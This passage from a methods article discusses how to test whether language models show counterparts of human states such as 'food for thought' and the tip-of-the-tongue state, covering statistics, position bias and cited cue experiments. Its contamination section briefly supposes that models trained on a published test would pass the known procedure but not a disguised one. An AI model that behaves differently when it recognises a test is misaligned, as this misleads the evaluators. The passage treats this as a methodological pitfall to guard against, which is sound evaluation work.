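The researcher should write down how she will interpret each pattern before she sees the data. If the model had none of the marks and she tested all five at the 5 percent level, she would have up to about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one anyway. She could also miss marks that are present. If the model has all five and each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting its mark, all five tests will succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), assuming the tests are independent. She should therefore count a mark as absent only if its interval excludes an effect of the size that people show.

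| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| All five marks appear, and none of the rival explanations accounts for them | A counterpart |
| Selection, cost, gain and satiation appear, but the model returns only after a neutral reminder | A partial counterpart, without return |
| Selection, cost and return appear, but the thinking brings no gain and the interest doesn't fade | A partial counterpart at most, closer to worry than to food for thought |
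| The model uses the phrase "food for thought" correctly, but treats open and settled passages alike or simply follows the labels | Mere grasp of the concept |
| The model can't recall the passage, doesn't care about the points, or produces intervals too wide to exclude either zero or a human-sized effect | No conclusion |

The invented data fit the first pattern. The model almost never returned without its notes, so the counterpart would belong to the model and its folder together. It would also cover only questions that have answers, because all 40 puzzles have them.

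When a failure to return is misleading, the most likely reason is that the model forgot the passage. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that three models got worse at following formatting instructions when they were also given extra tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell the most, by about 10 points on average. Adding one sentence that told the models to remember the instructions raised their success rates from 67–87 percent to 90–100 percent. A researcher who finds no return should therefore ask fresh copies what the passage was about. She could also show other copies a plain list of everything they did earlier, with the passage as one of four entries. A model that recalls the passage when asked but never returns to it, even after seeing the list, is probably not interested in it.

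Before concluding that a model has a "mere grasp of the concept", the researcher has to try the experiment on people and on a system built to pass it. People can do the same experiment with minutes instead of tokens and small sums of money instead of points. The system could be a program that opens the notes, has the model estimate how much more it could work out about each puzzle, and continues with the most promising one. If neither the people nor the system showed the marks, she would have to fix the experiment.

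### Common failures and how they appear in the data

*Position bias.* Most of the models in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game favoured the first potion listed, though Qwen3 favoured later ones. People didn't favour the first. Here, the model always reads the passage before the other jobs, so its note on the passage would normally be at the top of the folder. A model that simply opens the top note would then seem to return. The researcher can detect this bias by sorting the runs by the note's position. For example, the model might return in 45 percent of runs when the note is at the top and in 5 percent when it is lower down, for open and settled passages alike. Shuffling the notes keeps the bias from being mistaken for return, but the bias still adds returns unrelated to the puzzle, so the researcher should report the results for each position.

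*Training on the test.* A model that has seen the puzzles in training gets the held-out questions right before it has thought about them, perhaps 90 percent of the time, so thinking can barely improve its score. If its score falls to 50 percent on new puzzles of the same design, it was remembering the old ones. Once the experiment is published, later models may also learn from the article that returning to an open passage is a sign of food for thought, and return for that reason. They would then return often under the published procedure but rarely when the researcher disguises it, for instance as an afternoon's office work with customer letters as the passages. She can't rule out contamination by searching for the puzzles in known training text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, points out that finding no contamination reflects the limits of the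 method and of the researcher's access, and doesn't show that the training text was clean. As with the items that test the concept, she should write new puzzles for every model.

A researcher can mistake one model's habits for those of all models. Two hundred runs of one model resemble 200 visits by the same person. Molinaro and colleagues found little variation between runs of the same model and large differences between models. If one model returned to open passages 70 percent of the time and four others 5 percent of the time, the average would be 18 percent, which describes none of them. The researcher should therefore report each model separately and limit her conclusion to the models she tested.

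A habit can also depend on the story around the task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's better results with acrobatic moves didn't carry over to a version of the potion game with invented words. Results from toffee and sweet shops may be a poor guide to what the same model does with bridges, so the 40 pairs should cover many subjects.

### The same steps for the tip-of-the-tongue state

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state can't produce a word that she feels she knows. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) explains that she can often say what the word means and what letter it begins with, and that hearing its first sound is especially likely to bring it back. A model that can explain this has the concept. To test whether it also has the capacity, we again need a list of marks, a way to measure each one, and a control for the most obvious rival explanation.

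| Mark | Test | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing without naming | The model reads a description and fails to name the object | It doesn't know the word | Give it the word and have it choose the right description out of four |
| Help from a cue | The researcher supplies the first token of the answer | The cue gives the answer away | Supply an equally likely first token of a wrong answer |
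| Feeling of knowing | Before any cue, the model bets points on whether a cue will help | It can tell which words are easy for everyone | See whether another model's bets predict the outcome equally well |

Sok and colleagues tested the cue on 16 open models. They asked factual questions and, in a second condition, began the model's reply with the first token of the right answer. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's mistakes on English questions. But someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. So for four of the models, the researchers compared the right first token with a wrong one of the same kind, such as "L" for London, to which the model had given about the same probability. The models continued the right token more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared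 with 50 percent by chance. They seem to recognise some answers that they can't begin by themselves, so the cue does more than supply information.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, looked for the first mark inside three small models. He used descriptions of 200 objects and picked out the objects that a model couldn't name but could match to the right description. He then tested whether the model's internal states after a description and after a paraphrase agreed less for these objects than for objects it could name. In one model they did, but the result didn't hold up under further checks. In another, they agreed about equally well for both groups of objects, and the third model's results were inconclusive.

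Both studies treat the human state only as an analogy, and neither tested for a feeling of knowing, which the bets in the table would do. Suppose a model fails to name 200 objects and bets heavily on half of them. The cue then brings back the word for 45 percent of the heavy bets and 25 percent of the light ones. The difference is 20 points, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.066 and a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 33 points. Each object appears only once, so no correction for repetition is needed. If another model's bets predicted the outcome just as well, the first model's bets would probably reflect how common the words are. If the first model's own bets did clearly better, it would have some information about what it can nearly recall.
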